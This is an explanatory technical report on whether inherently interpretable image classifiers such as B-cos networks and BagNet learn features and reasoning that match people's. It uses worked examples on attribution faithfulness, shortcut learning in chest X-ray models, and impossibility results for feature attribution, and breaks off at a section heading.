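# Do inherently interpretable vision networks learn features that match human reasoning?

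## What the question asks

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label for it. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the labels come out right. People can't tell from reading the weights why a picture got its label. Some researchers therefore build inherently interpretable networks, in which an explanation of each decision is part of the computation that produces the decision. Many of these researchers also claim that such networks learn features people find meaningful. This claim is easily confused with the idea that the networks reason as people do.

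A classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays can illustrate the basic terms. The one studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) took X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides a network of this kind into a backbone, which turns the image into a set of features, and a classifier head, which turns the features into a prediction. The head computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities.

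The pneumonia detector has a convolutional backbone. Each unit multiplies a small window of the image by a grid of weights and adds up the products. The network applies the same grid across the whole image. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of earlier ones, so deeper units respond to larger areas. A vision transformer, the other common backbone, cuts the image into patches (196 if each is 16 pixels square) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then updates every patch with a weighted mixture of the others. The mixing weights are called attention, and a transformer has several units, called heads, that each compute their own set of weights in parallel.

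An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, assigns each pixel or region a share of the output. If the logit is a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, then pixel $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ and the contributions add up to the logit. A deep network has no single fixed weight per pixel, so someone has to choose a definition of each pixel's share.

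### Built in or added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. Grad-CAM, a popular method, takes the features in the last convolutional layer and uses the gradient of the logit (how much the logit would change if each feature changed slightly) to colour the image regions that matter to the logit. Running Grad-CAM doesn't change how the network computes the logit.

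Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet from a standard convolutional network. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image, at most 33 pixels square in the largest version they report. According to Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, this produces one heatmap per class, and the network picks the class whose heatmap values have the highest sum, so it cannot make a prediction without the heatmaps.

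Not everything inside a network explains it, though. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, require attributions to belong to the model, form the prediction directly through a simple operation, and apply to features a person can interpret. An internal map that passes through several complicated layers before it becomes a logit fails the second condition, which makes its colours hard to interpret.

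This report discusses five families of network. Dynamic-linear networks, such as B-cos networks, compute a matrix for each image and multiply the image by it to get the logits. Patch-based networks, such as BagNet, score small regions separately and add the scores. Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with learned reference features, which they display as patches of training images. Concept-bottleneck networks estimate a set of nameable properties, then classify the image from those estimates. Attribution-constrained networks learn to classify with a second training goal that shapes their attribution maps, often to resemble maps of the regions people look at or consider important.

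That last family only loosely fits the definition of inherent interpretability, because the map may still come from a post-hoc method. It is relevant here because its methods are designed directly for agreement with people. The "neural harmonizer" in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) trains networks to match human importance maps, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) similarly trains a vision transformer using maps that estimate where people look in a picture. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier jointly with a second network that outputs the explanation as a mask.

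### True of the model, or convincing to a person

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility, which come from research on language but also apply to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their worst-case example, a judge sees a predicted risk of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

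Conversely, an attribution map can look wrong to a person and still show correctly what the model uses. In 2020 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 from X-rays in the way recently published systems had done. Attribution maps for these networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the marks at the edge of an X-ray that tell left from right. The networks did rely on these markers, though a radiologist who saw the maps might well conclude that the mapping method was broken. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The style of the markers differed between the sources of positive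 and negative images, and on X-rays from other hospitals the networks lost half their predictive performance.

Data from Zech and colleagues show why a network would learn to do this. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This shows that the token can identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia detector used it.

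Newer models have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, was among the top concepts one such model used to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that attended to corner text instead of the lungs in 62% of 200 X-rays. Yet switching that head off in a diagnostic classifier changed predictions at about the same rate on the affected images (4.9%) as on the rest (5.2%). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with the text having little influence on the diagnosis. Painting over the text shifted the head's attention towards the lungs, but this doesn't show that the text affected the diagnosis.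 The marker swap in the COVID-19 study is better evidence of reliance because it changed the image and measured the output.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) still provides the best example of plausible maps that are false. It took trained networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, which destroys what the networks have learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change. A second test trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, produces strikingly similar images. Plain gradients and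 Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the failure is specific to particular methods. The randomisation test has since become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer with built-in patch-level explanations, whose maps do change when the weights are randomised.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people draw. That resemblance is evidence about the model only if the highlights are faithful to it. Faithfulness is hard to establish for ordinary networks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Building the explanation into the network is appealing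 largely because it promises to remove this problem.

### Four ways to match

"Matches human reasoning" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

The network may use the same evidence as people. To test this, researchers ask people to mark the regions that matter for recognising an object, then measure how much those regions overlap with the model's attribution map.

The network may have features that people recognise. The test is to show someone the images that activate an internal feature most strongly and ask what the feature stands for, or where it will respond in a new image.

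A network's similarity judgements may match people's. People see three images and choose the odd one out. The model's choice is the image left over after taking the two whose features are closest to each other.

Finally, the network may combine evidence the way a person does. BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch of an image and ignores how the patches are arranged, so it has no way to register that a face has its mouth above its eyes, which a person would notice. In 2019 it still placed the right answer among its top five guesses for 87.6% of test images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network's explanation can therefore be exact, and every patch it highlights sensible, even though the network combines the parts in a way no person does.

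Success on one of these tests is a poor predictor of success on another. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared scores for 42 models and found that overlap with human importance maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure of human likeness, including similarity judgements. Their threshold for significance was strict, so weak relations may exist. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the features of six vision transformers on 377 people. How well people could predict where a model's features would respond was nearly unrelated to whether the model attended to the regions people attend to (rank correlation 0.14). Predictability did correlate with agreement on broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (0.84). With six models, only a very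 large correlation could have reached significance, so the low figure is consistent with the larger comparison but can't rule out a moderate link.

### The argument for expecting a match

The case that interpretable design leads to human-like features is clearest for B-cos networks. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, argue that a single linear transform summarises everything the network does to a given image, and that training pushes the weights to align with patterns relevant to the task. Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024), in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, go further and write that alignment leaves their models "implicitly forced to learn more biomedically relevant and meaningful features". Written out as premises, and extended as far as the word "reasoning", the argument runs:

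1. The explanation accounts exactly for the output.
2. Training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of each class.
3. People recognise those patterns as relevant to the class.
4. The network combines the patterns as people would.

Premise 1 is a matter of arithmetic. It fails if the contributions don't add up to the logit, or if the picture people see leaves out a step between the contributions and the logit. Even when premise 1 holds, premise 3 can be false. Lobet and Chiaromonte's networks compute each logit as a sum of pixels multiplied by coefficients that the network computes anew for each image, so the coefficients explain the output by construction. Yet one version, with a crude final stage for producing the coefficients, classified synthetic shapes accurately while its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance.

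It would count against premise 2 if the trained weights pointed no closer to their inputs than an ordinary network's do, or if they aligned with patterns equally common in every class. But "typical of the class" means typical in the training data, so the hospital marker qualifies, as does the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network for detecting collapsed lungs reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

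The drain also shows that premise 3 can fail in two ways. People may not recognize a pattern, or they may recognize it and reject it as evidence. A doctor would reject a drain because a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. A fair test has to check for both kinds of failure, and participants shouldn't know which model they are judging.

The alignment mechanism gives no reason to believe premise 4, which needs separate support. It would fail if a network kept its answer when someone rearranged the parts of an image so that people changed theirs. It would also come under pressure if the network went wrong on different images from the ones that fool people. The usual measure of the latter is error consistency, which *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) defines as Cohen's kappa on two records of right and wrong answers:

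$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the person and the network are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

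High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high $\kappa$. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 current models identify objects from filled silhouettes and compared them with ten human observers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those shared as many errors with people as people shared with one another. Even for those four, the evidence on premise 4 is indirect, because a network and a person can misidentify the same silhouette for different reasons.

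## What building the explanation into the model guarantees

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building explanations into models. The usual alternative is to train a second, simpler model to imitate a network and offer the imitation as the explanation. Rudin argues that if the imitation agreed with the network on every input, nobody would need the network, because the imitation would do the same job and be readable. An imitation that agrees on only 90% of inputs is wrong about the network on the other 10%, and a user can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

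An imitation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release, using age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would attribute a high score to the defendant's race, which the original model never used.

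This argument works against explanations that imitate the network. It is harder to apply to attribution maps such as Grad-CAM's, which describe the network only partially, because a partial description can still be true. Rudin objects that these maps leave out too much. In one illustration, the maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether they show the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". Even if both maps correctly mark the pixels that the network uses, neither shows what the network does with them.

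Complete faithfulness doesn't help much by itself, though. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions the network applied to the input. This explanation would equal the model, as Rudin's argument requires, but it would be no use to a person. So an exact explanation also has to be short, and its parts have to mean something to the reader.

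Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability can cover every domain. For images, Rudin starts from how people explain visual judgements to each other, as when an expert points to parts of a picture and says why each one matters. Prototype networks copy this form by computing each class score as a weighted sum of similarities between parts of the new image and learned patches, such as a sparrow's head or throat. The explanation therefore has a human form by design, but Rudin's argument does not imply that the network measures similarity as people do.

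### Conditions on a built-in explanation

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) try to identify what makes a model readable. They begin with a linear model, $f(x) = \theta_1x_1 + \dots + \theta_nx_n$ plus a constant. It is readable because its features are measured quantities, each coefficient shows whether its feature counts for or against the prediction and by how much, and the terms add up. They then let a deep network choose new coefficients for each input, which gives $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$. They warn that without further constraints this model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, even though it still looks linear.

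An extreme case shows why. Take any classifier $f$, however opaque, and define the coefficients as

$$\theta_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The products of each coefficient and its pixel add up to exactly $f(x)$ for every image that isn't entirely black. But pixel $i$'s share of the total is $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, which depends only on pixel brightness. The husky and the flute would get the same map, up to an overall scale, and so would a trained network and a random one. An exact sum is therefore easy to produce and may reveal nothing about how the network reached its output.

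Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for three properties to rule out cases like this. Explanations should be explicit (people can understand them), faithful (the scores indicate true importance) and stable (similar inputs get similar explanations). Their formal definition covers models of the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

where the $h_i$ are features, either raw pixels or learned concepts. The definition has five conditions:

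- $g$ combines the terms additively, without interactions between them.
- Raising a term never lowers the output.
- The coefficients change only gradually as the features change.
- Each $h_i$ represents something a person can interpret.
- The number of features, $k$, is small.

A training penalty on any gap between the coefficients and the model's actual gradient enforces the condition on gradual change. Near each input, the model then has to behave like the linear model it appears to be. The brightness trick doesn't meet this requirement, because its coefficients generally differ from the gradient. In 2018, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting.

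Pixel maps have trouble with the last two conditions. An image 224 pixels square has 50,176 pixels, too many for $k$ to be small, and as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note, people rarely understand a picture in terms of pixels. They instead let the network learn its own concepts. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) object that this multiplies the outputs of two opaque networks, one producing the concepts and the other the coefficients. Ordinary networks already combine learned features linearly in their last layer, so it isn't clear what the second network adds.

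Lobet and Chiaromonte put the burden on the features instead. Written as a formula, their conditions for an "aligned" explanation require the model to compute its prediction as

$$\hat{y} = g\big(\hat{\pi}(x), z\big)$$

where $\hat{\pi}(x)$ are the attributions, $z$ are features that a person can fully interpret, and $g$ is a simple function such as a weighted sum. The user chooses $z$, and it can be the image itself. Their networks first process the image to produce one coefficient per pixel, then multiply the coefficients by the pixels and add up the results as the very last step. The coefficients really do come before the prediction and produce it.

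B-cos networks fail this strict test. They multiply by the image in the first layer, and a single set of coefficients appears only when someone collapses all the later layers into one matrix. Gradients also fail, because they are by-products of the computation.

Empty coefficients, such as the brightness ones above, would pass the test if a network computed them first and multiplied them by the image last. Lobet and Chiaromonte's version with the crude final stage comes close to this, since its coefficients hardly beat chance at picking out the relevant shapes. They suggest that such a network reaches its answer early and then carries it through to the coefficients. They say they have shifted the black box from the features to the coefficients, and a reader still can't see why the network produced those coefficients.

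To check whether the highlighted part of an image is enough to recover the prediction, researchers also multiply the image by its coefficients and feed the result back into the network. The basic networks are less accurate on this second pass. The drop is much smaller when training penalizes coefficients that change between the two passes, so whether the highlighted part is enough depends on the training and isn't guaranteed by how the explanation is defined.

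### Deriving the exact sum

Most of the networks in this field get their exact sum in a less direct way. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Now remove the bias. ReLU then amounts to multiplying each unit's value by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it isn't. For a network with one hidden layer this gives

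$$f(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1\,x$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights of the two layers and $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying the three matrices together gives a single matrix, $W(x) = W_2D(x)W_1$, so that

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Each additional layer adds another factor to the product. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) call this property dynamic linearity in *B-cos GNNs*, meaning that the matrix $W(x)$ may depend only on the input and the trained weights. Input $i$ contributes $W(x)_{ci}\,x_i$ to the logit of class $c$, and these contributions sum exactly to the logit. If the network keeps its biases, the formula becomes $W(x)x + b(x)$, and $b(x)$ is not attributed to any pixel.

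For example, suppose a small network receives the input (1, 2) and has two hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The units compute 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The output weights are (2, 1), so the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. Only the first hidden unit is on, so $W(x)$ is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The inputs contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the output of 6.

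Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reach the same numbers from a respected post-hoc method. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the change in each pixel:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial(\alpha x_i)}\,d\alpha$$

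In an ordinary network someone has to approximate the integral, which generally takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Without biases, brightening or dimming the whole image never switches a unit on or off, so $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. The gradient is then the same all along the line, and the integral reduces to

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

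One gradient calculation is enough. In the small network, the gradient is (2, 2) everywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 2), which gives 2 and 4 again.

Hesse and colleagues call these networks X-DNNs. Removing the bias from each layer of a regular network produces one, provided the network's activation and pooling functions scale with their input, as ReLU does. The attributions have every property that made Integrated Gradients attractive. They add up to the output, they are zero for any input that doesn't affect the output, and they are identical for two networks that compute the same function. In an ordinary network, multiplying input by gradient gives attributions that may not add up to the output, and that can be zero for an important feature when the output has levelled off.

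The practical appeal is speed. Some researchers penalise a network during training for relying on the wrong features, which requires computing attributions at every step. Hesse and colleagues cite a case where doing this with Integrated Gradients made training thirty times slower. In 2021 they found that removing biases had a "surprisingly minor" effect on accuracy in two areas of application. In 2026 Groß and colleagues also reported small losses in accuracy, compared with conventional networks, for B-cos networks that classify graphs such as molecules.

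A network without biases gives an all-black image a score of zero for every class, and a pixel with value zero always contributes zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so if the network takes raw brightness as its input, a dark region that reveals a collapsed lung could be decisive, yet the explanation would attribute almost nothing to it and instead highlight the brighter tissue around it. Böhle and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network each colour value together with its complement (one minus the value), so that a black pixel is no longer all zeros.

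### An exact sum need not predict an intervention

An input's contribution can differ from how much the output would fall without that input. In the small network, the second input contributed 4, but removing it lowers the output by only 3. When the input changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), the hidden units compute 1 and 1, so both are now on, and the output falls from 6 to 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

The unit with weights (1, −1) is responsible. It was off at (1, 2), so it had no role in the explanation. When the second input falls below 1, the unit switches on and adds to the output, offsetting part of the loss. The coefficients were right for the original input and correctly predict small changes, but they don't apply once a unit has switched. For example, lowering the second input from 2 to 1.9 lowers the output by 0.2, as the coefficient of 2 implies.

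No other way of dividing up the 6 would have worked. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, for a total of 5. An attribution that has to sum to 6 can't match both decreases, because the two inputs interact and a list of separate contributions can't represent an interaction.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this kind of prediction part of their definition of faithfulness. An attribution has to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance:

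$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \leq \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the change in the logit when someone intervenes, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the attribution implies, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. The small network's attribution is off by 1. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Blacking out part of a photograph may produce an image unlike anything in the network's training data. The output then reflects how the network extrapolates, which may have little to do with the role of the missing part.

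Their own model, Steerling-8B, works with text. Its training hides words at random, so a missing word is a familiar input, and they score a word by hiding it and measuring the change in the output. The model also passes its internal features through a layer of named concepts. The logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a residual, the part of the prediction that no concept accounts for. Madsen and colleagues count such an additive layer as having zero error for interventions on the concepts. An exact sum predicts the effect of an intervention when the weights stay fixed as someone changes the values being added. In a dynamic-linear network, changing the pixels also changes their weights, so the exact sum doesn't give the same guarantee.

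### Two objections

The derivation of dynamic linearity doesn't depend on the network being interpretable. The small network is an ordinary ReLU network with its biases removed, and Böhle and colleagues say that a linear transform accurately summarises any ReLU network for each input. They add that people generally can't make sense of these transforms, which also tend to do badly on measures of explanation quality. Exactness therefore can't be what makes a B-cos network readable, since unreadable networks have equally exact summaries.

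The reply is that B-cos networks also have the alignment described earlier, so the summary matrix should show patterns the network has learned to detect. Groß and colleagues likewise write that the decomposition has content "beyond formal exactness", which ReLU networks generally lack.

The answer is fair, but it implies that only evidence about alignment, not the arithmetic, can support the claim about recognisable features.

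A more technical objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They imagine a user who looks only at an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes, for example whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average on a baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function). Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, are both. For any rule that the user adopts,

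$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \leq 1$$

where Spec is the rule's worst rate of correct answers among models that behave one way, and Sens is its worst rate among models that behave the other way. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the user has no guarantee of beating a coin.

The proof relies on the baseline, which may be far from the image. A complete attribution has to account for the whole difference in the model's output between the two, so someone can keep the model fixed near the image and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they like.

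Built-in attributions in a bias-free network are complete and linear, since they equal Integrated Gradients. But the theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include all the bent versions, and bias-free networks don't include them all. Halving every pixel halves the output, so the output at one image fixes the output at every point between that image and black. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply. Dividing a pixel's attribution by the pixel's value, if it isn't zero, also gives the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

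The problem comes back for larger changes. The table shows three versions of the small network that differ only in their output weights but have the same output and the same explanation at (1, 2).

| Output weights | Output at (1, 2) | Contributions | Output at (1, 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 2 and 4 | 2 | −4 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 | −3 |
| (2, 5) | 6 | 2 and 4 | 7 | +1 |

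In the last version, removing the input that "contributed 4" raises the output. A user who saw only the explanation couldn't tell which of the three networks produced it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks in 2022. On images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. They changed single pixels, a severe test because one pixel rarely matters much in a photograph. They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times, which works just as well on a network with a built-in explanation.

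*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked line by line, needs only the Rashomon property, which concerns the many models that can fit the same data about equally well. A built-in explanation is faithful to its own network, so it will probably be unstable from one training run to the next. Madsen and colleagues similarly note that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

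Rudin draws a hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If many different models fit the data, one of them is probably a model that people can interpret. Both conclusions can be true, and together they suggest caution about any single network whose evidence looks sensible, because another training run might have led the network to use different evidence.

### BagNet: an exact explanation of an unfamiliar way of seeing

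BagNet avoids most of these problems. Brendel and Bethge built it by replacing most of the 3-by-3 windows in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1-by-1 windows, which don't mix neighbouring positions. As a result, each unit in the last layer can respond only to a small patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network turns each patch into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns those features into evidence for each class. The logit for a class is the average of its evidence over all patches.

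This gives a guarantee that the small network lacks. If someone alters two parts of an image that are further apart than the width of a patch, the combined effect on the logit is exactly the sum of the separate effects, so there is no interaction between them for the explanation to miss. The guarantee doesn't cover interactions within a patch. Many layers of an ordinary network still determine how much evidence a patch provides, and the heatmap doesn't show how.

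In 2019 the version with 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of the image, placed the right answer among its top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet images. That matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, about 2% of the image, the figure rose to 87.6%. VGG-16, an ordinary network that can combine information from across the image, scored 90.1%. So a network can come close to VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together, and training for accuracy on such images does little to make a network learn this.

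The design makes the evidence easy to find. Brendel and Bethge searched for the image patches that gave each class the most support. A person would accept some of them as evidence, such as the beak for a flamingo, but not others. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who photograph a tench tend to be holding it up. It identified book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because of some green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's when one sees only the patch.

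These mistakes are understandable, which is a real benefit of the design, but they come from a network that looks at small patches of an image separately and adds up the evidence. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image containing only five unconnected wheels. A person would see five wheels, but a network of this kind would find more evidence for "bicycle" there than in a normal photograph of a bicycle, because it ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle.

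BagNet ignores how the parts of an image are arranged, as a direct consequence of the restriction that makes its explanation exact, but not all image classifiers do. VGG-16, an opaque network, does seem to depend on arrangement much less than people do. Brendel and Bethge tested it on images that kept the local textures of the originals but scrambled their layout. The scrambling made the task much harder for people, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Even in 2019, however, deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of an image. The networks of 2026 that beat people at naming filled silhouettes must be using shape, since a silhouette has no texture inside it.

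BagNet's heatmap of the five wheels can be exactly right but cannot show that the frame is missing, because no term in the sum depends on whether the wheels are attached to anything.

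## Training weights to match image patterns

An exact sum doesn't make a dynamic-linear network's weights readable, so some researchers have tried to change the weights. They build units that respond strongly only when the weights point in the same direction as the input, then train the network in a way that requires strong responses. If this works, the weights come to resemble patterns in the training images, and a picture of the weights shows those patterns.

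Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, built the first networks of this kind, CoDA networks. An ordinary unit stores one list of weights (a weight vector) and applies it to every input. A CoDA unit computes a new weight vector for each input $x$:

$$w(x) = g(UVx + b), \qquad \text{output} = w(x)^\top x$$

Training adjusts the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the vector $b$, while $g$ rescales the resulting weights to a length of at most 1. The output equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. It therefore can't exceed the length of the input, and it approaches that limit only when the weights and the input point the same way.

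This has a trivial solution in which $UV$ passes the input through unchanged, so the weights match every input perfectly and the unit responds to everything. Böhle and colleagues prevent this by making $U$ and $V$ narrow, so that the weights can only be mixtures of a few stored patterns. The unit then gets its largest average output by storing the patterns that occur most often. In one demonstration, they gave a unit room for three patterns and trained it to respond strongly to 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. The stored patterns were the three digits without the noise.

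In 2021 a CoDA network scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 scored 93.0%, and the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola scored 78.5%. But training was slow, and Böhle and colleagues had results for only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on which the network scored 76.5%. In *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) then scaled up to ImageNet by joining CoDA layers to a conventional network. Explanations of the output could then start from features in an intermediate layer instead of pixels.

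### The B-cos unit

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, go back to storing one weight vector per unit. Only its scale depends on the input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $B$ is a number the designer chooses. Since $\hat{w}^\top x$ is the length of $x$ times the cosine, the size of the output is $\|x\|\,|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^B$, which can never exceed $\|x\|$. With $B = 1$, the extra cosine factor disappears and the unit is an ordinary linear unit with a weight vector of length 1.

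For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With $B = 2$, a unit with weights (1, 0) computes 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, then multiplies this by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the input, 3/5 = 0.6, to output 1.8. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, computes 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Its cosine is 1, so it outputs 5. Linear units would output 3 and 5, so the cosine factor reduces the misaligned unit's output from 60% of the maximum to 36%.

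To explain the output, one moves the cosine factor onto the weights. The misaligned unit then has effective weights of 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and its two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0. The aligned unit keeps its weights, and its inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Doing this for every unit in a layer gives a matrix $\widetilde{W}_j(a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$, and multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives one matrix for the whole network:

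$$W(x) = \widetilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\widetilde{W}_1(x), \qquad f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution map for class $c$ multiplies row $c$ of this matrix by the image, entry by entry:

$$s_c(x) = [W(x)]_c \odot x$$

The cosine makes each unit non-linear when $B$ is above 1, so a B-cos network doesn't need ReLU.

In the ReLU networks of the previous section, the effective weights are also the gradient, so they predict the effect of a small change to the input. In a B-cos unit, the cosine changes with the input, but $W(x)$ treats it as fixed. The second input of the misaligned unit contributes 0, yet raising it from 4 to 5 turns the input vector further from the weights and lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.54. Setting it to 0 raises the output to 3. Integrated Gradients accounts for the changing cosine and would assign the two inputs about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add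 up to 1.8. So in B-cos networks, the built-in contributions no longer equal those from Integrated Gradients, and they no longer reliably predict the effect of small changes.

### Why training turns the weights towards the input

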